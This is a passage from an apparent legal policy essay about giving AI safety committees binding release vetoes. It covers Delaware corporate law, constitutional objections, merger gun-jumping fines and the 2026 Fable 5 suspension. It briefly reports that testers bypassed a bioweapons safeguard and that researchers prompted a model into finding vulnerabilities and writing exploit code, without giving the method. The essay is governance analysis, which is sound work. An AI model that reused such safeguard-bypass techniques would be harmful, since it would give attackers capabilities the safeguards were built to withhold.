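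The trigger is the most important change. "Without written approval" is a fact a judge can check, and it covers a company that never asks the committee, as happened with the Deployment Safety Board and GPT-4 in India. Another securities rule shows how much difference a factual trigger makes. In 2002 a listed company had five business days to report that its auditor had resigned or been dismissed, and to disclose any recent disagreements between them. According to GAO, the SEC received about 2,800 such reports in fiscal year 2002, roughly half of them because the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had collapsed. The other 1,400 or so still far outnumbered the handful of Section 10A notices each year. Changes of auditor are much more common than unremedied crimes, but a company also doesn't have to accuse anybody to report one.

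The chair should be able to send the notice without going through the company's lawyers. Committee members normally owe the company a duty of confidentiality, so the law would have to exempt the notice from that duty. The law should not treat resignation as an alternative to sending the notice, because resignation would remove an objector just before the launch.

Keeping the whole notice secret would weaken it. Outsiders cannot judge how the SEC handles individual notices, because they are confidential. The SEC argues, plausibly, that confidential notices still improve public statements, since a company is unlikely to publish something that contradicts what it has told the regulator. A safety committee's objection may describe exactly how testers got past a safeguard, and that part has to stay secret, but the company can publish the kind of risk involved, the committee's conclusion and its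 own reply.

The Xerox case shows that immunity from lawsuits is not enough protection, because KPMG could move its own partner to other work without suing him. The law could forbid a company to remove a committee member between the start of a review and a year after the notice, except for misconduct confirmed by a court. For the same period, it should protect employees who gave the committee evidence. In its settlement, KPMG agreed to document its reasons whenever it took a lead partner off an audit early. Developers could likewise record why they reassign safety testers.

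A judge could enforce the waiting period quickly. The regulator would need to show only that the company planned to release the model and that ten days had not passed since a complete notice arrived. If the company sent the notice late or left out the risk report, it would delay its own launch.

### Notice after an open-weight release

In the example from earlier sections, testers have broken a second repair to the safeguard against biological weapons, and the full board overrides the committee on Friday 24 July. Suppose the company plans to publish the model's parameters for download instead of selling access online.

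| Date | If notice may follow the release | If notice must come ten days before |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 24 July | The company publishes the parameters that evening | The company notifies the regulator and keeps the parameters private |
| 25–26 July | Users download the files and repost them | The model stays inside the company |
| Monday 27 July | The company's notice falls due | The regulator reads the objection and questions the testers |
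| Tuesday 28 July | If the company has sent nothing, the chair notifies the regulator | The regulator asks a court to stop the release |
| Friday 31 July | A judge orders the company to take the files down | A judge bars the release until a hearing |
| Monday 3 August | Copies remain available elsewhere | Without a court order, the company could publish |

If notice comes after the release, the regulator learns of the override on the next business day and gets an order within a week, which is too late to recover the files. The notice could serve as evidence for a fine, and the regulator could warn health authorities and companies that sell synthetic DNA, but it could not fix the flaw in the safeguard.

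If the company had launched an online service instead, an order on 31 July would have cut off access after a week. Late notice also does less damage in accounting because a company can correct its accounts, as Xerox did when it eventually restated $6.1 billion of equipment revenue.

### Would committees stop objecting?

A notice requirement does not necessarily deter an override. At the start of the same example, on 25 May, engineers needed three weeks to repair the safeguard, and a rival was due to launch on 8 June. If the committee had only an advisory role and the company sent an override notice that day, it could launch ten days later, on 4 June, four days before the rival. Management would wait for the repair only if it feared what the regulator might do in those ten days, or how a court would later treat a written warning. Management would have little reason to fear a regulator that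 lacked the power or staff to act.

The effect on the committee is more worrying. If a formal objection triggered the notice, each member would know that voting to object meant sending the government a complaint about colleagues. Many would prefer to ask for more data or express concern without a vote. That may still work when management cooperates, as it apparently has at OpenAI. But if management refused to wait, the regulator would receive no notice because the committee had not formally objected.

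The main reason to base the trigger on missing approval is that members who have doubts can withhold their signatures without having to accuse anyone. In the hold described earlier, a release can go ahead if the committee fails to answer management's response in time. The company would still have to notify the regulator that it had no approval, but it could do so during the last ten days of the hold without delaying the release further.

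Management would then press the members to sign. BDO's partners gave in to that kind of pressure, even though the firm's manual required a memo setting out the evidence and the alternatives, and every partner consulted was supposed to confirm agreement with it. The partners wrote a memo and agreed with it, but nobody outside BDO and its client had to read it at the time.

A committee should therefore send the regulator its approvals as well as its refusals. Each approval would list any objection a member raised and the test result that answered it. The developer with three models in the earlier example would file six of these a year, which even a small agency could read. Members would find it harder to drop an objection without a reason, and sending a refusal would feel less like reporting a crime because it would be one of several routine filings.

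## Moelis and related rulings: whether a court would uphold a committee's power

A rule requiring the committee's written approval before a model's release is useful only if a court will enforce it. In Delaware, the main doubt comes from section 141(a), which leaves management to the board unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. A committee veto takes one decision away from the board, so the company could argue that the veto was never valid. Since 2024, Delaware's courts and legislature have largely settled how much of a board's power a company can sign away.

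### The founder's 18 approval rights

In 2014 the investment bank Moelis & Company signed an agreement with entities controlled by its founder, Ken Moelis. The agreement required the board to get their written consent before taking any of 18 kinds of action, including adopting a budget, borrowing more than $20 million, appointing a senior officer and renaming the company. A pension fund that held shares sued almost nine years later.

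In February 2024 Vice Chancellor Laster struck down the approval rights. Section 141(a) does not restrict ordinary commercial contracts, but he decided this agreement governed the company from within. With the 18 requirements in place, he wrote, "the Board is not really a board". He objected to them as a group and did not decide whether a smaller set would be lawful, so a single veto over model releases might have survived under his ruling. But at a company that mainly sells access to its models, that veto would cover much of the business.

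The Delaware General Assembly responded within months with *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024), which added section 122(18). This section lets a company promise a current or prospective shareholder that it will get the approval of "one or more persons or bodies" before taking a specified action. Hiatt (2025) notes that shareholders often use such agreements to keep control after their voting power has shrunk. A nonprofit that founded an AI company could use one for the same purpose.

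On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision because the pension fund had sued too late. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026), the justices did not decide whether the approval rights were valid. They also did not consider section 122(18), because the legislature had exempted pending lawsuits.

Lateness is a defence only if a provision is voidable, meaning that it takes effect until a court annuls it. A void provision never has any effect, so a challenge to it is never too late. Potter Anderson's *W. Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co* explains that the court treated a provision as voidable if the company could lawfully have achieved the same result in another way. Moelis could have put all the approval rights in its charter, so they were voidable, and the three-year limit for challenging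 them had started to run in 2014.

A veto written into the wrong document is now likely to stand until somebody challenges it, and shareholders normally have about three years to do so. But the ruling concerned a shareholder's lawsuit, and a court might treat the delay differently if a company ignored its own agreement and raised section 141(a) as a defence.

### Where to write the veto

The document that contains a veto determines who can remove it and who can ask a court to enforce it.

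| Where the veto is written | Who can revoke it | Who can sue to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The full board | In practice the company, if its board agrees |
| Contract with a shareholder | The company and that shareholder together | The shareholder |
| Company charter | The board and a majority of shareholder votes, or more if the charter requires it | Probably any shareholder |
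| Statute | The legislature | Whoever the statute names |

A board resolution gives the committee's veto the least protection, because the full board can revoke the veto the day after the committee uses it. If managers launch a model before the board revokes the veto, they have disobeyed the board, but the board decides whether the company sues them.

Committee members may be unable to sue on the company's behalf. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to let a director who was not a shareholder bring such a suit. Shareholders can, but they usually have to ask the board to act first or show why asking would be pointless, and that argument can take longer than a week. Giving each committee member a share would remove one obstacle, but a clause giving members their own right to sue would be better.

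A contract under section 122(18) avoids most of these problems because the shareholder who signed it can sue directly. The Act sets no minimum shareholding, so a safety nonprofit with one share could apparently sign such a contract. The company must receive something in return, but the Delaware law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2024) considers this requirement easy to meet because the board need not set an amount if the agreement clearly gives the company some benefit. OpenAI's contract with its Foundation, a large shareholder, appears to fit the section well. An outside ethics board that owns no shares would still have to rely on the older case law.

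Under the Act, a contract that restricts a launch can expose the company to a court order or damages, but not its directors personally. The directors keep their ordinary legal duties when they decide whether to perform or break the contract, and a judge can refuse to enforce a contract that conflicts with those duties.

A developer's lawyers might therefore ask for an explicit exception. Laster (2026), in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*, approved a settlement containing one. Goosehead's board normally needs its founders' consent for major decisions. It can now act without that consent if it reasonably determines that its legal duties require it to, usually after giving the founders notice and a hearing. In a safety contract, the same clause would let directors override the committee by finding that a delay would harm shareholders too much. The nonprofit could challenge that finding,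 but the judge would then have to examine the launch decision. OpenAI's directors would find the exception harder to use, because they must ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety matters.

It is less clear whether a contract can control who sits on the committee. Laster's 2024 ruling also struck down Ken Moelis's right to place his nominees on board committees, because the statute leaves those appointments to the board. The Supreme Court did not review that point because Ken Moelis's side had given up the right. Section 122(18) is probably broad enough to cover such a clause in a new contract, but no appeal court appears to have confirmed this.

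A charter is the safest private document for a committee's power, because section 141(a) itself allows a charter to limit the board. In *Goosehead*, Laster inferred that a charter can limit even a board's most basic powers and can require somebody's consent before the board acts. He is a trial judge, but his inferences follow naturally from the Supreme Court's decision that all 18 of Moelis's approval rights could have gone into its charter.

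A charter's weakness is that shareholders can always amend it. They can normally approve an amendment in writing, without a meeting, unless the charter forbids this. A founder with most of the votes and a friendly board could therefore delete the committee's veto in an afternoon, before a launch.

The charter can prevent that by requiring the consent of a special class of shares. If the same class elects the safety directors, under the Delaware Code only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. A nonprofit that held those shares could protect both the veto and the directors who use it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust already elects directors through such a class.

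### Whether California could require a committee

A statute would be harder to remove than any of these documents, but the only statute for which section 141(a) makes an exception is Delaware's own corporation law. A California statute would have to overcome the internal affairs rule, under which the law of the state of incorporation governs relations among a company, its directors and its shareholders. The rule prevents a company from having to follow one state's law on board votes and another's on shareholder votes.

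The Delaware Supreme Court applied the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of the state of incorporation governs a company's internal affairs, in *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005). VantagePoint held most of the preferred shares in Examen, a Delaware company, and wanted to block a merger. California law would have given the preferred shareholders a separate vote if Examen did most of its business in California and most of its voting shares were held there, but Delaware law did not. The court applied Delaware law and suggested that the US Constitution required it to. In 1982, however, a California appeal court had applied the same California statute to a Utah company and found no constitutional obstacle. Whether a safety committee's power would be upheld might therefore depend on which state's courts heard the case first.

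Two later California laws went further, requiring public companies headquartered in the state, wherever incorporated, to put women and members of under-represented groups on their boards. Both laws failed, though apparently not because of the internal affairs rule. In 2021 a federal appeals court let a shareholder challenge the law on women directors as sex discrimination, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Must Defend Quota on Women Corporate Board Members* (2021). State courts then blocked both laws under California's constitution, as Perkins Coie's *California’s “Underrepresented Communities” Board Diversity Law Struck Down in Federal Court* recounts. In May 2023 a federal judge struck down the law on under-represented groups as an unconstitutional racial and ethnic quota. Proskauer's *Federal Court Invalidates California’s Board Diversity Statute* reports that the court had already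 dismissed the internal affairs claim against that law.

A safety committee law would not classify directors by race or sex, so the grounds on which courts struck down the diversity laws would not apply. The dismissal of the claim gives California's position some support, but one trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, and a Delaware judge would probably follow *VantagePoint*.

California could avoid most of the dispute by regulating the release instead of the board. A law could require a developer to get written approval from a qualified reviewer, independent of management, before offering a frontier model in California. The developer could choose a board committee, a trust or an outside body as the reviewer. A judge would be more likely to see this as a product safety rule than as an attempt to reorganise a Delaware company.

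*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models, partly because computing thresholds go out of date quickly. The argument is persuasive on which companies a law should cover. But the more a state prescribes how those companies govern themselves, the more open its law is to the internal affairs objection.

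Congress does not face this problem, because a valid federal law overrides state corporation law. Congress already gave audit committees their own powers in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, and it could do the same for safety committees.

### Delay as a restriction on speech

Even if Congress made holds compulsory, a developer could argue that releasing a model is protected speech and that a hold is a prior restraint, meaning a government order that stops publication in advance. American courts rarely allow prior restraints.

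The claim has some support, since federal appeal courts held in 2000 and 2001 that the First Amendment can protect computer code. But in the second case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did, not at any idea it expressed. The best defence of a hold is similarly that the law delays a model because of what it can do, such as break into computers, not because of the opinions it expresses.

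That defence is weaker for the biological weapons safeguard in the earlier example, because the danger there is that the model gives people information. It is also weaker for an open-weight release, which looks more like publication than an online service does. The developer's speech claim is therefore strongest for open-weight releases, which are also the hardest to undo.

No court appears to have ruled on a compulsory delay to a model's release, and the recent cases concern other questions. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* reports that a federal judge ruled in September 2026 that Montana's law on AI deepfakes in elections violated the First Amendment. That law restricted political content, so the ruling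 offers little guidance on a hold based on failed safety tests.

A Minnesota case shows that a developer also has to raise the objection in time. xAI challenged a state ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. It requested an emergency order three days before the ban took effect, though the governor had signed the law nearly three months earlier. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the judge refused because of the delay. On 4 September 2026 the judge also denied a longer-lasting injunction, mainly because xAI had not acted promptly or shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed. A court might likewise refuse to block a hold law if the developer waited until launch week to challenge it.

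If a court did treat a release as speech, a short hold would be much easier to defend than a permanent veto. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed states to review films before screening only if the censor decided quickly, went to court to justify any ban, and could get a prompt ruling. The ten-day notice proposed earlier, after which a regulator must seek an injunction, follows the same pattern. The 30-day hold with an extension would be harder to defend, especially for open weights.

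Duties to explain can also be challenged in court. White & Case's *AI meets the gavel* describes constitutional challenges to AI disclosure laws. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech. A duty to give a confidential notice containing test results and dates would be easier to defend than a duty to publish opinions about a controversial risk.

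### Public power in private hands

A developer might also object that the law gives public power to private people. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. A safety committee would also have legal power to stop a business from selling its product, though its members would hold no public office.

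The comparison is weak if the committee controls only its own company. Its members could not impose costs on a rival, and for more than 20 years Congress has let audit committees veto certain purchases. The objection would be stronger against an outside committee that reviewed several developers, particularly if its members had worked for one of them or owned its shares.

The Supreme Court made the objection less likely to succeed in June 2025. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, it upheld a telecommunications subsidy scheme in which a private company helped to calculate the charges, because the federal regulator kept the final decision. A law giving a safety committee a veto would be in a similar position if it set out the grounds for refusal and let a regulator review the committee's refusals. Review would make the veto less final but give the company a way to end a deadlock.

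### Federal policy against state laws

The third constitutional objection applies only to state laws, and the federal government is pressing it. President Trump ordered a crackdown on state AI regulation in December 2025, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). A month later, the Department of Justice set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, for example on the ground that they "unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce".

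An executive order cannot override a state law by itself. Only Congress, or an agency using power Congress has given it, can do that. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Congress has not enacted the draft. If it did, a state law requiring committee approval during training would clearly be at risk, while one limited to public release would be easier to defend.

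The Justice Department's first intervention did not test the point. In April 2026 it joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI Act, which is meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems. Officials objected that the law forced "woke DEI ideology" on companies, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's complaint did not mention effects on other states. A release hold that did not concern a model's views would not raise the same objection.

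The interstate commerce argument would remain. California's best answer is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld the state's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the farms affected were in other states. California could likewise set conditions for models offered to Californians. A developer could reply that nobody can confine downloaded weights to the other 49 states, so California would in effect be delaying the release for the whole country. *Ross* makes that argument difficult but does not rule it out.

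### The firmest ground before a launch

A short hold written into a federal statute, which a named regulator could sue to enforce, would have the best chance of stopping a launch over management's objection. The internal affairs rule and the federal challenge to state laws would not apply, and the time limit would help defend the hold against a First Amendment challenge. A judge could also enforce it quickly, without assessing the model's risks. A permanent statutory veto would give the committee more formal power but would be much more vulnerable on First Amendment grounds.

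No such statute exists, so for now the most reliable power is one that a company accepts voluntarily. The First Amendment restricts governments, not a company's own charter, and a veto that shareholders adopt gives nobody public power. A developer that wanted to bind itself could put the veto in its charter, protect it with a special class of shares, and sign a section 122(18) contract with the nonprofit that holds those shares. The contract should also state that an unapproved release would cause irreparable harm. Delaware judges often give weight to such a clause, and it would save the nonprofit from having to prove that harm in the few days before a launch.

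## Illumina–Grail and Claude Fable 5: enforcement after release

If no court grants an injunction before launch, a court or regulator has to deal with a model that people are already using. No AI developer appears to have released a model in defiance of a binding veto, so there is no direct evidence of what would happen. Merger law offers an analogy. In 2021 the gene-sequencing company Illumina completed its takeover of Grail while the European Commission was still reviewing the deal. The nearest AI case is Anthropic's withdrawal of two new models in June 2026, although that followed a government order rather than a broken veto.

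### How Illumina bought Grail without permission

Illumina founded Grail, which develops blood tests for cancer, in 2016 and spun it off the same year. In September 2020 Illumina announced that it would buy Grail back for about $8 billion. Grail had no revenue, so the purchase fell below the thresholds at which companies must notify the European Commission or a national authority. After receiving a complaint, the Commission invited EU member states to refer the deal to it anyway. France did so and five other countries joined the request, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024).

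European law forbids companies to complete a merger until the Commission has cleared it. The Commission opened an in-depth investigation into Illumina's purchase of Grail in July 2021, and Illumina completed the purchase in August. A competition lawyer quoted in Chemistry World's *EU and US competition authorities object to firms completing merger without approval* thought the companies had chosen to risk a "gargantuan fine" rather than pay a break-up fee, the sum due if the deal fell through.

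The European Commission took more than two months to order Illumina and Grail to stay separate. It prohibited the merger in September 2022 and fined Illumina €432 million in July 2023, according to the Commission's *Commission approves Illumina's plan to unwind its completed acquisition of GRAIL*. It fined Grail a symbolic €1,000. In October 2023 it ordered Illumina to give Grail up and to keep funding its work until then, according to the Commission's *Commission orders Illumina to unwind its completed acquisition of GRAIL*. Illumina gave Grail up in June 2024, almost three years after the purchase. The FTC also opposed the deal, so the Commission's order may not have been the only reason.

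The fine was 10% of Illumina's worldwide turnover, the most the law allowed. The previous record fine for closing a deal early, set in 2018, was €124.5 million, according to Davis Polk's *European Commission imposes highest ever gun-jumping fine* (2023). The Commission found that Illumina had "strategically weighed up" the risk of a fine against the break-up fee, as quoted in a summary on Mondaq. The law firm Willkie (2023) adds that, in the Commission's view, Illumina had also considered the profits it could make by closing early, even if it later had to sell Grail.

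Illumina said it had expected the fine and had already set the money aside (Diagnostics World, 2023). The reserve is weak evidence of its motives in 2021, because accounting rules generally require a company to record a loss once it becomes probable. But the fine was about $479 million, or 6% of the purchase price, and a buyer that badly wants a company might accept that extra cost.

### The judgment that cancelled the fine

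On 3 September 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had never had the power to review the deal, because the national authorities could not have examined it under their own laws and so could not refer it to the Commission. The prohibition, the order to unwind and the fine all lost their legal basis, and Illumina did not have to pay the €432 million, according to Mondaq. The law firm Wilson Sonsini called the victory "somewhat pyrrhic" in *Illumina/Grail* because Illumina had already parted with Grail.

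An AI developer in the same position would do better than Illumina. If it ignored a committee's veto and a court later found the veto invalid, it would owe nothing and keep the customers it had won in the meantime. Its lawyers would therefore discount any threatened fine by their chance of defeating the veto. Constitutional objections to a release hold can weaken it even if they eventually fail, as long as management finds them plausible in the week before a launch.

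The EU's General Court upheld the Commission's jurisdiction over the Illumina–Grail deal in 2022, but the Court of Justice reversed that ruling two years later. An early court victory would therefore not settle whether a regulator has jurisdiction. The Court of Justice stressed that companies must be able to work out easily whether a deal needs review, by which authority and under what procedure. A law on safety committees would need to be equally clear about which developers and releases it covers, because a court could undo years of enforcement if the regulator had read the law too broadly.

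A regulator can reduce the problem by getting a court order before the release. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the US Supreme Court upheld contempt convictions of marchers who had disobeyed an injunction without first challenging it, even though the injunction was constitutionally doubtful. A developer that thinks a veto is invalid can risk releasing the model and proving its case later, but once a judge has ordered it to wait, it normally has to make that argument before launching.

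### What closing early costs in the United States

American penalties for closing a merger early are much smaller. The maximum is $53,088 per day of violation, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). It did not rise with inflation in 2026 because OMB, the White House budget office, cancelled that year's adjustment.

The record settlement came on 7 January 2025, when three oil producers agreed to pay $5.6 million for coordinating their businesses before the waiting period ended. EP Energy, the company being sold, paid half, and the two buyers, XCL and Verdun, were jointly responsible for the rest, according to Gibson Dunn (2025). Legal Dive reported that the companies coordinated for 94 days and that the deal was worth $1.4 billion, so the penalty was 0.4% of the price. A few months earlier, Legends Hospitality had settled a similar case for $3.5 million.

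Like drug sponsors, merging companies presumably have other reasons to wait. A buyer that closes early still needs the same agency's goodwill for the rest of the review, and its lenders may refuse to finance an unlawful deal.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that demonstrated an exploit. Their report reached the government.

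On Friday 12 June, officials telephoned Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026). That detail comes from a single unnamed source, who also said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment. The formal order arrived at 5.21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from the two models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

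Nobody had vetoed the release, and Anthropic had not defied anyone. Anthropic also disputed the danger because, in its tests, several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. The case shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model (one that runs only on servers the developer or its partners control) worldwide within hours.

Much of the burden fell on customers. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their own software had to find and then reroute or disable every connection to it, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Many could fall back on Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that the order did not affect. Security teams had a harder time, because they had been using Mythos to find flaws before attackers did. Within two days, more than a hundred technology and security executives had asked the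 administration to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). The disruption they described was real, but their claim that the product posed no real risk deserves some caution because they wanted it back.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) cites a source who put their number at more than 100. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but also stopped more coding requests that were harmless.

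Anthropic itself seems to have lost little revenue. *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, left its estimate of Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2027 unchanged at $93 billion, but cut the chance that Anthropic would go public before late May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. Anthropic priced its share sale on 18 November.

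A withdrawal order can protect the public, but it does little to deter management from releasing a model against a veto. A developer that has to withdraw the model ends up roughly where it would have been if it had obeyed, plus some extra days of sales.

Sudden withdrawal also has drawbacks for the regulator. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) expected rival developers to hesitate before their next launch and foreign customers to look for models made in their own countries. Anthropic made a narrower complaint, that the letter gave no specific reasons. A committee would at least avoid that criticism if its written objection accompanied the request for a withdrawal order.

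### If Anthropic had published the weights

If Anthropic had instead released Fable 5's parameters for download on 9 June, users would have had three days to copy them before the order arrived, and nobody could have recalled those copies.

The repair would have failed too, because the new classifier screens requests on their way to Anthropic's model, and anyone running a private copy could leave the classifier out.

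An order would still have had some effect. The largest models need expensive hardware, so many people would use an open-weight release through a cloud company, and a court could order the main cloud companies to stop offering it. That would reduce casual misuse, but it would do much less against a hostile government or a criminal group with its own machines, which are among the most important users to stop when guarding against serious hacking.

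### Fines measured in minutes

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, an average of about $185 million a day, or $128,000 a minute. Kitson (2026) reported in *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue* that revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, revenue for 2026 will be about $50 billion.

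| Penalty | Amount | Time Anthropic needs to take in that much |
|---|---|---|
| One day of closing a US merger early, at the maximum | $53,088 | 25 seconds |
| One violation of California's SB 53, at the maximum | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| Repeat violation in New York or Illinois, at the maximum | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| Record US settlement for closing early | $5.6 million | 44 minutes |
| 3% of yearly turnover | $1.5 billion | 8 days |
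| 10% of yearly turnover | $5 billion | 27 days |

The EU's AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. European merger law allows fines of up to 10% of turnover.

When a company is growing this fast, the size of a percentage fine still depends heavily on which year's turnover is used. Kitson reports that third-quarter revenue was 12 times that of a year earlier, which puts the 2025 quarter at about $1.4 billion. If that quarter was typical of 2025, a fine of 10% of the previous year's turnover would be about $570 million, or three days of current revenue. A statute should base the fine on revenue from the four most recent quarters, or on the latest quarter's revenue multiplied by four.

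Whether even a $5 billion fine would deter a launch depends on how much management expects to gain and how likely it thinks the fine is. The company in the running example wanted to launch on 1 June but could not lawfully do so until 14 July. If it had Anthropic's revenue, it would take in about $7.9 billion over those 43 days. If launching early raised sales by 5%, it would gain about $400 million.

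A $1 million fine would not affect that decision. A $5 billion fine would be more than 12 times the gain, but management would multiply it by the chance of having to pay, and the early launch would still look profitable if that chance were below about 8%. With a fine of 3% of turnover, the break-even chance would be about 27%, and a developer with a decent legal argument and a slow regulator might well estimate its risk at less than that. This calculation leaves out the cost of running the model, which would reduce the gain, and the customers who would stay after the first six weeks, which would increase it.

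Daily penalties have a similar flaw. The Commission could have charged Illumina up to 5% of its average daily turnover for every day it disobeyed the order to unwind. For Anthropic, 5% would be about $9 million a day. If the forbidden model accounted for much more than 5% of sales, the company could keep it online and pay the penalty from its revenue. A daily penalty for an AI release should therefore exceed the model's daily revenue.

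### Remedies for a breached veto

| Remedy | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency injunction | Effective before launch | Effective only before the first download |
| Withdrawal order | Effective within hours | Limits use through large hosts, but cannot recover copies |
| Surrender of profits | Useful if the law counts revenue | Weak, because the developer may have sold nothing |
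| Turnover-based fine | Deters if it is large and likely | Deters in the same way, but repairs nothing |
| Personal penalties for executives | Deter a knowing breach | Deter a knowing breach, which matters more here |
| Exclusion from government contracts | Depends on the company's public-sector sales | Depends on the same sales |

A federal judge can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the company first if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. That allows time for a fuller hearing, but somebody has to know about the launch in advance to request the order before it happens. A company willing to ignore a veto may also skip the override notice, and the committee's chair can send one only after hearing about the launch. The employees who prepare the release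 therefore need a way to report it.

For open weights, the law could also require the company to keep the final files behind a system that needs two approvals for any external transfer, one of them from the committee or an outside custodian. Engineers with enough access could probably get around it, but they would have to do so deliberately and would leave evidence for a court.

A judge will order a withdrawal more readily if customers have an alternative. Developers should therefore have to keep the previous model running for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, after each launch. The order could also exempt vetted users, as the government did with Mythos 5 on 26 June. It should also stop the developer from using the withdrawn model internally, for example to write its successor's code. The Commission similarly kept Grail separate so that Illumina could not absorb the business while the case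 continued.

Making a company surrender its profits works badly if it spends more than it earns, though the penalty seems well suited to companies that treat fines as a cost of doing business. Anthropic took in $17 billion in one quarter and still made an operating loss. Such a developer could argue that its unlawful launch had produced no profit, or that customers would otherwise have bought its older model. The law could avoid both arguments by taking all the revenue from the forbidden model, without deducting costs. But if the developer had given the weights away, there might be no revenue to take, even though the release had made the company famous.

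Penalties on executives avoid some of these problems because a person's income is much smaller than a frontier developer's. The American merger statute makes officers and directors liable for the daily penalty of $53,088, which would worry almost any manager. A release law could require the chief executive to certify in writing before each launch that the committee had approved that version of the model. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act requires a similar certification for company accounts, and executives who knowingly certify false ones can go to prison. The release law should also bar the company from reimbursing an executive's fine.

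The threat of prosecution should cover only knowing breaches. An executive could honestly believe that a small update did not count as a release, and managers who feared prosecution for such a mistake would send the committee every trivial change.

The US government has already tried something like excluding a developer from government work, though for a different reason. In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The dispute was about Anthropic's refusal to let its technology be used for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The company warned investors of possible material losses, but its revenue kept rising steeply, which suggests that exclusion might not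 deter a developer with few public-sector sales.

The same case is a reason to limit the remedy, because a government could use exclusion to punish a developer for an unrelated disagreement. The law should therefore require a court to find that the company breached the veto, and should set an end date for the exclusion. If the model's weights were open, exclusion also wouldn't prevent an agency from downloading the forbidden model.

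## Blue Bell, Boeing and research board suits: personal liability of committee members

Safety committee members could be sued over their votes, either by shareholders or victims for approving a dangerous model, or for lost sales after blocking a profitable one. Under current American law, both risks are small, though not equal, for a director who acts honestly and keeps good records.

### The duty to oversee

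In Delaware, a shareholder suing over a harmful release would probably rely on *In re Caremark*, a 1996 Court of Chancery ruling. It requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for learning about serious problems in the company, and to monitor it. Directors breach this duty if they make no real attempt to create the system or if they consciously ignore its warnings, known as red flags.

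Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019) explains that a shareholder who sues directors has to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their jobs or ignored red flags. A disaster or a failed reporting system doesn't prove a breach.

The claim also belongs to the company, so any damages normally go to the company and not to the people who were hurt. A shareholder who sues on its behalf must first show why the board cannot decide whether to sue, usually because most directors might be liable themselves. If a model harmed strangers but cost its developer nothing, a Caremark claim would have no loss to recover.

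### Blue Bell and Boeing

In 2015 investigators traced a listeria outbreak to the Texas ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries. Three people died. The company recalled its products and needed emergency investment to survive. A shareholder, Jack Marchand, sued the directors. The Court of Chancery dismissed his case, but the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously revived it in June 2019 (Atkins and Lockwood, *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*, 2019).

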